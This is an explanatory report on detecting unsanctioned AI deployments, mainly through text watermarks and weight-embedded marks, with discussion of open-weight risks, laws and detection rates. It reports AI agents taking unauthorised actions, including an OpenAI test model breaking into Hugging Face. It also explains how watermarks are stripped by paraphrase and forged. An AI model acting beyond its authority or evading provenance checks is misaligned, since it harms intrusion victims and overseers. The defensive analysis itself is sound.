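# Using sanctioned AI systems to detect and counter unsanctioned ones

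## The proposal and the background it needs

Some researchers and policy writers have proposed using approved AI systems to find, identify and stop AI systems that run without supervision. The proposals range from labeling AI output to having one AI disable another. The shared concern is models that anyone can download, alter and run in private, where neither the developer nor a government can monitor them or switch them off.

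A *sanctioned system* is an AI system that a recognised authority or provider approves and can monitor, update or withdraw. An *unsanctioned system* runs without such approval or supervision, whether or not it does any harm. These terms describe a *deployment*, meaning a particular running copy of a model with its hardware, software and operator. The same model can run under its developer's supervision on one server and unsupervised on another.

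The distinction concerns approval and supervision, not safety. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both closed commercial models with their makers' safeguards in place. In more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged a single violation of its usage policy, and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Approved models can also misbehave without a criminal behind them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. (An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can browse, run code or send messages over many steps.)

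An unsanctioned system may be doing useful work. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, which defended itself with the help of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

### Open weights

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests, while the developer of an *open-weight* model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model.

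People have good reasons to want open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists several: no data goes back to the provider, users can adapt the model to a specific task, and nobody else can alter or retire the model they are using. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) finds that businesses adopt open-weight models for lower cost, data privacy and greater control, often without attending to the risks.

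Most of what makes a hosted model safe runs on the provider's servers, outside the model's weights. The provider checks accounts, filters requests and answers, keeps logs and bans abusive customers. A downloaded copy comes without these safeguards. It does keep its refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often undo this easily. AISI's testers met little resistance from recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but its refusals did not stop the testers.

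A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. It can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone install that version or delete the old one, and copies may already be on private machines that nobody monitors. If the provider of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can patch the model the same day or withdraw it. AISI says these options "are lost permanently" for an open-weight model.

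So control at the source ends the day a model is published. Uren concludes that governments should stop trying to keep dangerous models out of bad hands, which he calls "an unwinnable battle", and should instead secure the computers those models might attack. The proposals to police unsanctioned systems are based on the same facts and add a more active defence.

### What people have proposed

The proposals give sanctioned systems three jobs: recognising what AI has produced, recognising where an unsanctioned system is running, and countering it.

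The broadest version is the "digital immune system" that Nouri (2025) describes in *To defend against malicious AI*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Nouri argues that American policy has relied on two measures and that neither will be enough. The first is keeping advanced chips from rivals, but China has responded by building its own chips and networking them in large numbers. The second is the safeguards that AI companies build into their models, which do nothing about open models of comparable power that other people are free to modify. Nouri wants to add a third measure, "defensive AI". Developers would train these models on large records of normal activity and on known patterns of attack, so that they learn what is normal in a given setting, flag departures from it and act to contain the threat, if necessary before any human has noticed.

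In one of Nouri's examples, a model that has learned a power grid's normal readings could flag odd voltage flows before equipment fails. Another model, inside a DNA synthesis laboratory, could compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it finds a match. A third could look for synthetic images and coordinated bot accounts during a crisis. Nouri proposes that the federal government fund the research, have a public-private coalition test the products, and help small utilities and local governments install them. He also wants the defensive systems to be hard to tamper with, since they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure.

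Most of this does not depend on telling sanctioned from unsanctioned AI. The grid monitor reacts to a strange voltage whether a person, an approved model or a downloaded one caused it. This avoids the hard problem of identification, but it also means that Nouri's essay offers less support than its title suggests for hunting particular AI systems. The essay cites banks' fraud detection and email providers' phishing filters as precedents, but both get corrections that someone looking for hidden AI agents may seldom get. A bank, for example, soon hears from its customers which alarms were wrong.

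Other proposals aim at the AI system itself. In the forum post *we need a lot more rogue agent honeypots*, Ozyrus suggests scattering decoys that would attract only a runaway agent and using the results as a "threat barometer". Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has put decoy servers online to catch autonomous AI hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes adopting the warning indicators that intelligence agencies use to spot a coming crisis. The most aggressive idea is to build AI to fight a rogue AI. Vermeer, in a 2025 analysis for the research organisation RAND, judged this speculative and liable to create new dangers.

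As an example of what AI can already do, Nouri points to a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems automatically found and patched software flaws. But patching a flaw is a different task from repelling an intruder who is already inside a system. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference in August 2026 that fully automated attacks had become real, but that there had been no equivalent demonstration of fully automated defence. Automated defence may well catch up with automated attacks.

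### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Whether sanctioned systems could police unsanctioned ones depends partly on which are more capable. The best closed models lead the best open ones by some months, though the size of the lead depends on the skill and on how one measures it.

By the newest estimate, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on a common index and measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November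 4, and the other 29 days are the time since that release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index in May and found an average lag of four months since January.

Hacking skill matters more here, and the gap there looks somewhat wider. AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the seven-month figure because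 it rests on fewer tests. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

More recently, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, stood where the leading closed models had been six to seven months before. AISI measured from one release date to another, while Epoch counted back from October, so Epoch's figure includes the time since GLM-5.3's release and doesn't show that the gap is widening again. The scores suggest that open models are following quickly. In July AISI had declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April. By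 October GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index, against 162 and 165 for those two, though the leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

All these comparisons leave out models that laboratories keep to themselves, so a defender with access to one would have a longer lead. But an attacker does not need the best model. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Open models are also cheap to run. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. A lead of a few months in quality may therefore matter little if an attacker can make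 about seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, which seems right. If the pattern holds, a downloadable model will match today's best public closed models within a year, but without the safeguards, and no one will be able to withdraw it.

### Three different targets

The term "unsanctioned" covers cases that have little in common except the lack of approval, and a tool that works in one case may be useless or harmful in another.

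Most unsanctioned deployments are probably harmless. For example, a firm might run an open-weight model on its own machines to save money or keep customer records in-house, and nobody needs to stop it. At most, a regulator or business partner might want to know that the model is there or that it produced a given document, and labels and disclosure rules would be enough for that. A defensive system that treated every unapproved model as hostile would have attacked Hugging Face's GLM-5.2 during a break-in.

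A criminal's model is a tool that a person operates, as when overseas hackers used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in July 2026. In such cases it matters who the operator is and what they are doing, and knowing which model produced the commands doesn't tell us either. Uren writes of the hacker with the approved models that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same until one knows the user's intent. Ordinary police work still applies because a person can be careless. The hacker Uren describes had edited his résumé on the server from which he launched his attacks.

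The remaining case is an agent that acts without any operator's authority. The Institute for Security and Technology defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Arresting someone would not end such an incident, and the threat of punishment would not deter anyone. The defender has to find and cut off the hardware the agent runs on and any copies it has made. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face is an intermediate case, because it exceeded what its operator had authorised but still had an operator.

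Victims can find these cases hard to tell apart, because an intrusion does not by itself show who ordered it. RAND ran an exercise in which participants, playing the US National Security Council, had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) reports that identifying who or what was responsible emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it.

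### Counting a detector's mistakes

Every detection method misses some targets and wrongly flags other things. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 servers, 100 of which run an unsanctioned model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs an unsanctioned model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The *true positive rate* is the share of targets that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Two other measures depend on where the detector is used. The *base rate* is the share of all examined items that are targets, here 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are targets, here 90 of 99, or about 91%.

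All four figures depend on what counts as a target. If criminals run five of the 100 unsanctioned models and the scanner flagged all five, then for a police force looking only for criminals, the same 99 flags include 94 mistakes. The true positive rate rises to 100%, the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%, and precision falls from 91% to 5%.

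## Marking the output of sanctioned models

A company that runs a closed model cannot control where customers copy its output, but it can mark that output. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the software adds while generating text and that anyone with the right key can test for. Watermarking could help to find unsanctioned systems by elimination. If every sanctioned system marked its output, a checker could set that output aside, and any remaining AI text would have come from an unsanctioned system. This only works if the marks are reliable and few people write text of their own, and neither is true in general.

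### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which often has 50,000 or more. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random, and watermarking alters this draw.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that many later ones build on. Before each draw, the software does four things:

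1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which produces a random-looking number that is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

The detector does not need the model. Someone who knows the hash rule can rebuild the list for each position and count the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will hit green about as often as chance dictates, while a marked model will hit it more often. The test is

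z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what unmarked text would average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen by chance to about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000.

If each word counts as one token and half the vocabulary is green, unmarked 200-word passages would average 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A passage with 130 green words has z = 30/7.07 = 4.24, and the detector flags it.

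Suppose an editor without the key replaces half the words at random. In the scheme above, each word determines the green list for the next word, so one replacement can remove the evidence at two positions. A word still carries evidence only if it and the word before it both survived, which is true of a quarter of the positions. The expected green count is then about 107.5 and z is 1.06, a value that unmarked text would reach about one time in seven. If the green list were the same at every position, the 100 surviving words would include about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50, for a total of 115 and a z of 2.12.

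*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives the general rule that if a scheme uses h earlier tokens and an editor replaces a share d of all tokens, the remaining signal is (1 − d)^(h+1) of the original. Google's scheme generally uses four earlier tokens, so replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves 59% of the signal and replacing half leaves 3%. The length of text needed for a given level of confidence grows with the inverse square of the signal, so even the 10% edit nearly triples the length needed. A fixed green list (h = 0) keeps much more of its signal after editing, but outsiders can work it out more easily.

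The scheme also needs the model to have more than one likely next word. After "Barack", the next word is almost certainly "Obama", and a small bonus will not change that, whichever list "Obama" is on. Text this predictable is called *low-entropy*. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model called OPT-1.3B, and the misses were mainly low-entropy passages, typically ones the model had memorised. Repetition can cause false positives: if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name many times could look marked. Counting each repeated pair only once avoids this. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test gives more false positives in practice than the formula predicts, so the rate of 3 in 100,000 is approximate.

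### Google's tournament

The green-list bonus slightly changes what the model is likely to write. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind scheme that can avoid this by keeping the model's probabilities and changing only the source of the randomness.

Suppose a model has written "The river was wide and". The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to get a seed, then uses the seed to give every word in the vocabulary three scores, each 0 or 1. It then draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, so likely words can appear several times.

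| Candidate | Times drawn | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| slow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| deep | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eight candidates compete in random pairs. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first score wins each pair, and ties are broken at random. Suppose "slow" beats one "calm", "deep" beats another, the third "calm" wins a tie with "brown", and the second "deep" wins a tie with the second "slow". The second round uses the second score, and "slow" beats one "deep" while "calm" beats the other. The final uses the third score, and "calm" beats "slow", so the model outputs "calm".

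The detector recomputes the scores for every word in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. Marked text averages a little more, because words with high scores tend to win. In the first round, if the two candidates in a match are the same word, the winner has a first score of 1 half the time. If they are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so three times in four. Delbianco and colleagues write the winner's average first score as 1/2 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws give the same word. If the model's real probabilities matched the table (3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8), C would be 0.28 and the average first score would be 0.68. If the model is certain of the next word, C is 1 and there is no signal.

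Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds instead of three. When each match has two candidates, the watermark doesn't change how often each word comes up, averaged over seeds. Matches with more candidates make the watermark stronger but distort the text.

Google tested the scheme on live Gemini traffic by sending some queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is good evidence that users don't notice the mark, but the trial did not measure how often a detector finds it.

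Independent work has also mostly found that the watermark preserves output quality. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested the open-source version on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The watermark affected prose no more than changing the random seed did. On programming problems, it lowered Llama's success rate by 3.1 percentage points but did not lower Gemma's.

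### Who marks text now

Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, and Anthropic began marking Claude's in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, applied worldwide because the company had no durable way to limit it to Europe. Anthropic has since extended the watermark to earlier models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models going back to Opus 3 and warns that several of the older ones may not mark text reliably under some settings.

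Anthropic acknowledges several limits. Short texts contain too little evidence for the detector. Factual passages and code carry less of the mark because the model has few choices about what to write. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, since a person may have written the text and used Claude to translate it. Anthropic cannot use its key to recognise the output of any other company's model.

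OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues report two of its reasons: even a low false positive rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text at OpenAI's scale, and the burden would fall disproportionately on non-native speakers who rely more on AI for help with writing. OpenAI has since signed the European code of practice, which commits signatories to marking AI output.

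Outsiders cannot check most of what the companies say about their marks. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no provider has released matched samples with and without its watermark, or disclosed whether it switches the watermark off for predictable text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some others.

### What European and Californian law require

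Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the main reason for the new marks. Since August 2, 2026, it has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to make the output machine-readable and detectable as artificial. Systems already on the market had until December 2. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. AI that merely assists with standard editing is exempt, as are systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) puts the likely maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

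The Commission published the final version of the accompanying Code of Practice in June. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it has to show by other means that it complies. Garina summarises the four commitments for providers: mark the output, offer a way to detect the marks, test how well both work, and document compliance and cooperate with the authorities. According to the Code, no single technique meets all four legal requirements, so providers should use several layers, usually signed metadata plus a watermark.

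*Provenance metadata* is a record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. In the common C2PA standard, which camera makers also use, the record carries a cryptographic signature, so a checker can verify who issued it. Anthropic attaches one to image files that Claude produces. Unlike a watermark, the record is unambiguous when present, but a screenshot or format conversion can accidentally destroy it, and copying and pasting plain text removes it.

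For this reason, the Code makes an exception for free-form text, which needs only one layer of marking. Delbianco and colleagues report that signatories must watermark texts longer than 200 tokens. Signatories may restrict access to their text detectors while the results remain unreliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use them. They must also make watermark detection interoperable by February 2, 2027.

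That last duty matters a great deal for the plan to set sanctioned output aside. Each provider has its own key, so at present a checker would have to query every provider's detector, and the false positives would add up. With ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, a checker who accepted any positive result as proof of sanctioned origin would mistake about 10% of unmarked, unsanctioned texts for sanctioned ones.

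The European Commission counted 266 signatories on November 18, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list did not include DeepSeek or the Chinese developers of Kimi and GLM. In any case, a signature binds only the company that gives it. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that marking is hard to enforce on open models that other people run, since SynthID-Text works at the moment of sampling and does not alter the weights. (Some researchers have tried to train the mark into the weights instead.)

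California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" (quoted in Tamim and Khan, 2026, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*). *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) adds that the act will require large platforms to avoid stripping marks from the content they host, where technically feasible.

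### How often detectors find the mark

Published detection rates vary widely, and some are low even for unedited text. Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text at a 1% false positive rate and detected it in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On code, detection was barely better than chance, and 25% to 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. Google also distributes a trained detector, which may do better than the simple averaging used in these tests.

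Tamim and Khan detected an even smaller share of watermarked text. They generated 30 passages with each of three schemes, and their detectors caught 9 with the green-list scheme, 5 with a fixed-list variant and 6 with SynthID-Text. Thirty passages is a small sample, but the gap between their 30% for the green-list scheme and the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported for it is too large to be chance.

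The models may be part of the explanation. OPT-1.3B is old, and its predictions of the next word are often uncertain. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to make more certain predictions, and that training on human feedback can increase that certainty. More certain predictions leave less room for a mark. The benchmark in *Watermark under Fire* (2024) fits this account. Tamim and Khan report that, under the same attack, detection of the green-list mark was 86% on an OPT model and 33% on the newer LLaMA3. If this is right, text watermarks will tend to get fainter as models improve, unless providers accept some loss of quality to strengthen them.

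Paraphrasing does much more damage than light editing. When Tamim and Khan had a small open-weight model reword the texts, the detectors missed 98% to 100% of the marks they had found before. Those figures come from many rewordings of only 20 detected passages, so they are less reliable than they look. The same SynthID-Text setup also wrongly flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human texts. *Watermark under Fire* reports a smaller drop in detection under moderate paraphrasing, from 99.8% to 49.8% for SynthID-Text, but a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten schemes in that benchmark.

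*Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, found that the most effective paraphrasing tool it tested defeated SynthID-Text in only 14% of cases, and translation in 2% to 3%. But earlier research cited by Nemecek and colleagues found that text watermarks do not survive translation, and Anthropic says translation can erase its own. Nemecek and colleagues also warn that results from existing benchmarks are hard to compare because they use different text lengths, attacks and false positive rates. The safest reading is that a long passage of prose pasted unchanged has a good chance of being detected, but a short passage or one rewritten by another model does not.

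In simulations by Delbianco and colleagues, the mark was easier to detect in longer texts. With a tenth of the tokens replaced, their detector confirmed the mark in 24% of 200-token texts and 90% of 3,200-token texts. The simulations also show that a provider can badly underestimate how many marked documents its detector misses. A detector calibrated on unedited text, with thresholds meant to miss 10% of marked documents, missed between 80% and 99.8% after 15% of the tokens were replaced. Delbianco and colleagues propose stating how much editing the calibration covers and reporting "inconclusive" for any text outside that range. When they calibrated the detector on text with the same amount of editing as the text under test, it classified most of the heavily edited documents as inconclusive and wrongly ruled out the mark in no more than about 10% of cases.

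### The impossibility argument

Better engineering might narrow these gaps, but only up to a theoretical limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which resist a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with limited computing power can remove without noticeably spoiling the output. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. First, the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead from one good answer to a wide range of others.

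A detector with few false positives must treat only a small fraction of good answers as marked. An attacker who keeps making small changes to a marked answer, rejecting any that lower its quality, will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one given enough steps. The attacker can do this without the key and without knowing which scheme is in use. The new answer doesn't have to mean the same as the old one either. For example, a student who wants to hide the source of an essay only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

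In experiments on three schemes, the attack lowered average z-scores from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5, and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the original texts only slightly better than the attacked versions.

One can dispute the second assumption, because for some prompts the good answers are few or far apart, and small steps won't lead from one to another. Zhang and colleagues reply that watermarking also requires a choice of good answers, so nobody can watermark the answer to a question that has exactly one good answer. The first assumption gets easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually also recognise one.

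The more effective reply is to accept the theorem and dispute its importance. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem rules out a universal guarantee but does not make every watermark useless. Zhang and colleagues agree that weak watermarks can make cheating or spreading misinformation harder, and can help developers keep AI text out of training data. Edwards expects that most people will never bother with removal tools.

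The theorem has limited relevance to finding unsanctioned systems, because the output of an unmarked model has no mark to remove. It concerns people who use a marked model and want to hide the fact, such as a criminal working through a commercial service.

### Forged marks

Outsiders can also forge a model's watermark on text it didn't write, which is called *spoofing*. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an outsider could learn enough from a marked model's public interface both to strip its watermark and to forge it on human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for under $50, against schemes that experts had considered secure.

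Making a watermark more robust does not prevent spoofing and may make it easier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Pang and colleagues that robust watermarks are inherently open to spoofing. A watermark that survives small edits also survives a small edit that reverses the meaning. If someone adds a "not" to a watermarked paragraph of medical advice, the detector will still attribute the altered text to the provider.

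So a detected mark isn't enough to show that a system is sanctioned. An unsanctioned system whose output carried a forged mark would look approved, and a forger could also make a provider appear responsible for text that its model never generated. Some schemes avoid the first kind of forgery by using a private key to make the mark and a public key that can only check it. But in the *Vaporizer* tests, a publicly detectable watermark weakened faster under editing than SynthID-Text did, which is roughly what we would expect from the trade-off.

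### What a missing mark proves

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, people wrote 600, sanctioned models wrote 300, and unsanctioned models wrote 100. Detectors that find the mark in 90% of the sanctioned texts and never raise a false alarm would flag 270 texts. The other 730 would include 600 human texts, 30 sanctioned texts that the detectors missed, and the 100 unsanctioned texts, so only 13.7% of the unflagged texts would come from unsanctioned models.

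The 90% is generous, given the measurements above. The table shows the same calculation with a perfect detector and with the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured at 200 tokens.

| Sanctioned texts detected | Texts with no detected mark | Unsanctioned share of those |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 700 | 14.3% |
| 90% | 730 | 13.7% |
| 39% | 883 | 11.3% |

Unsanctioned models wrote 10% of all the texts, and even a perfect watermark detector would raise their share only to 14.3% of the unmarked texts. Improving the watermark hardly helps, because people wrote most of the unmarked texts. To pick out the unsanctioned ones, a checker would need a way to tell unmarked AI text from human writing.

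Edwards worries that if most digital text carries a mark, platforms and courts may start to treat a missing mark as a sign of deception. In the example, this would put all 600 human authors under suspicion.

A missing mark would be much stronger evidence of an unsanctioned system in a channel where people write nothing, such as messages between automated agents. Without the 600 human texts, a detector that catches 90% of marked texts would leave 130 texts unmarked, and 77% of them would be unsanctioned. At 39% detection, the share would be 35%. Monitoring such channels may be the most promising use of text watermarks against unsanctioned systems, but agents mostly exchange short messages, commands and code, which carry the least of the mark.

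## Building watermarks into open weights

Google and Anthropic watermark text through the software that picks each word, but someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses that software. Software without the marking step produces unmarked text of the same quality. A developer who wants to recognise text from an open-weight model therefore has to put the watermark in the weights, so that any ordinary software will reproduce it.

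### Putting the mark in the weights

One approach is to teach the model the watermark, as in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The developer runs one copy of the model with the green-list scheme and trains a second copy to imitate it. The second copy learns to prefer green words, and the developer publishes that copy. Researchers call this method KGW-D. KGW is the usual name for the green-list scheme, and D stands for distillation, or training one model to imitate another.

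The imitation is imperfect. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-3-8B in this way and found that it favoured green words less than its teacher did. The chance that a marked text would score higher than an unmarked one fell from 99% to 84%. Their method, OpenMark, instead trains the watermarking rule together with the model, so the detector looks for the pattern the model has actually learned.

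Another approach is to change the weights directly. In GaussMark, by Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, the developer adds a small random number to each of a chosen set of weights and keeps the list of numbers as the key. To test a text, the developer works out how those weights would have to change to make the text more likely (the *gradient*), and checks whether that direction lines up with the key. As Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, write it, the score is

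ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where ξ is the key, σ is the standard deviation of its numbers and g is the gradient. Because the key is random, the score of any unrelated text follows a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a 1% chance of a false alarm, whoever or whatever wrote the text.

In GaussMark, larger random changes make the mark easier to detect but the writing worse. MarkTune starts with a small change and then trains the model further, rewarding it for text that scores high on the GaussMark test and penalising it for poor writing. At a 1% false positive rate, this raised detection of 200-token news passages from 78.8% to 96.4% on Qwen3-4B and from 71.2% to 98.2% on Llama2-7B. The text became slightly more predictable to another model, which counts as an improvement, but slightly less like human writing on a second measure.

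*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) changes only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for every word. The changed layer groups contexts by meaning and favours a different green list for each group, so a paraphrase will tend to have the same list as the original. The detector measures how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the unmarked one. Unlike GaussMark's score, this score has no fixed distribution for unwatermarked text, so the developer has to find a threshold by experiment.

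These methods all test the suspect text without querying the suspect model, unlike planted ownership checks such as Song, Shen and colleagues' *SAME* (2026), in which the owner has to send the model secret queries. But only someone with the developer's key can run the test, and most of these detectors also need the original, unmarked weights.

### One mark from embedding to detection

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed a mark for *mixture-of-experts* models, a common type in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. They had stolen weights in mind, but the problem is the same for published ones.

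The developer uses a secret number to select a green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and three experts, one in each of three later layers. In the small model OLMoE, those three come from 104 candidates. The developer then trains only these experts, so that the model is more likely to choose a green word next whenever the router uses one of them, and otherwise behaves as before. The training changes at most 0.006% of the model's parameters.

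To test a text, the developer runs it through a private copy of the marked model. The router's choice at each token depends only on the text so far, so the copy will make nearly the same choices as the model that wrote the text. This tells the developer where the secret experts were active, which on OLMoE is a little over a third of positions. The score is

Z = (H − Σμ) / √(Σμ(1 − μ))

where H is the number of green words that follow those positions and μ is the probability that the unmarked model would have chosen a green word at each one. Suppose a 300-token text has 100 such positions and μ is 0.25 at every one. The unmarked model would average 25 green words, with a standard deviation of 4.33. If the text has 40, Z is 3.46.

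Subtracting μ matters because the green list never changes. A text about a subject whose vocabulary happens to be green would otherwise look marked.

te Lintelo and colleagues set the threshold using about 1,000 texts from each of four innocent sources: people, the unmarked model, a different model family, and a version of the unmarked model with some harmless extra training. They used the strictest of the four resulting thresholds. A threshold based only on the unmarked model's text would have wrongly flagged 4.7% of human text on OLMoE, where the target was 1%.

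Across eight models, the detector identified an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts at a 1% false positive rate, but only about half of 100-token texts. The mark lowered average benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and coding accuracy by 1.8. It also raised *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, by 14%.

### Survival after further training

People who download open-weight models often train them further for their own purposes, which gradually removes the watermark even if nobody is trying to. Xue and colleagues traced the loss to the red words in ordinary text. As the model learns to predict them, it loses its preference for green ones. The watermark survived when they trained a watermarked model on watermarked text instead.

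The table gives the share of marked texts detected after further training. KGW-D appears in all three sets of experiments.

| Model | Further training | False positive rate | Newer method | KGW-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1,000 steps, web text | 1% | WoE, 60.4% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,000 steps, web text | 1% | WoE, 65.5% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 300 steps, mathematics | 5% | OpenMark, 70% | 48% |
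| LLaMA-3-8B | 300 steps, mathematics | 1% | OpenMark, 43% | 20% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 5% | OpenMark, 37% | 23% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1,500 steps, mathematics | 1% | OpenMark, 17% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Instructions; tested on news | 1% | OpenStamp, 100% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Instructions; tested on instruction answers | 1% | OpenStamp, 69.9% | 9.0% |

On the first two models, GaussMark kept 38.5% and 37.2%. Zhao and colleagues also report that MarkTune remained readily detectable after 1,500 steps on web text, while GaussMark and KGW-D did not.

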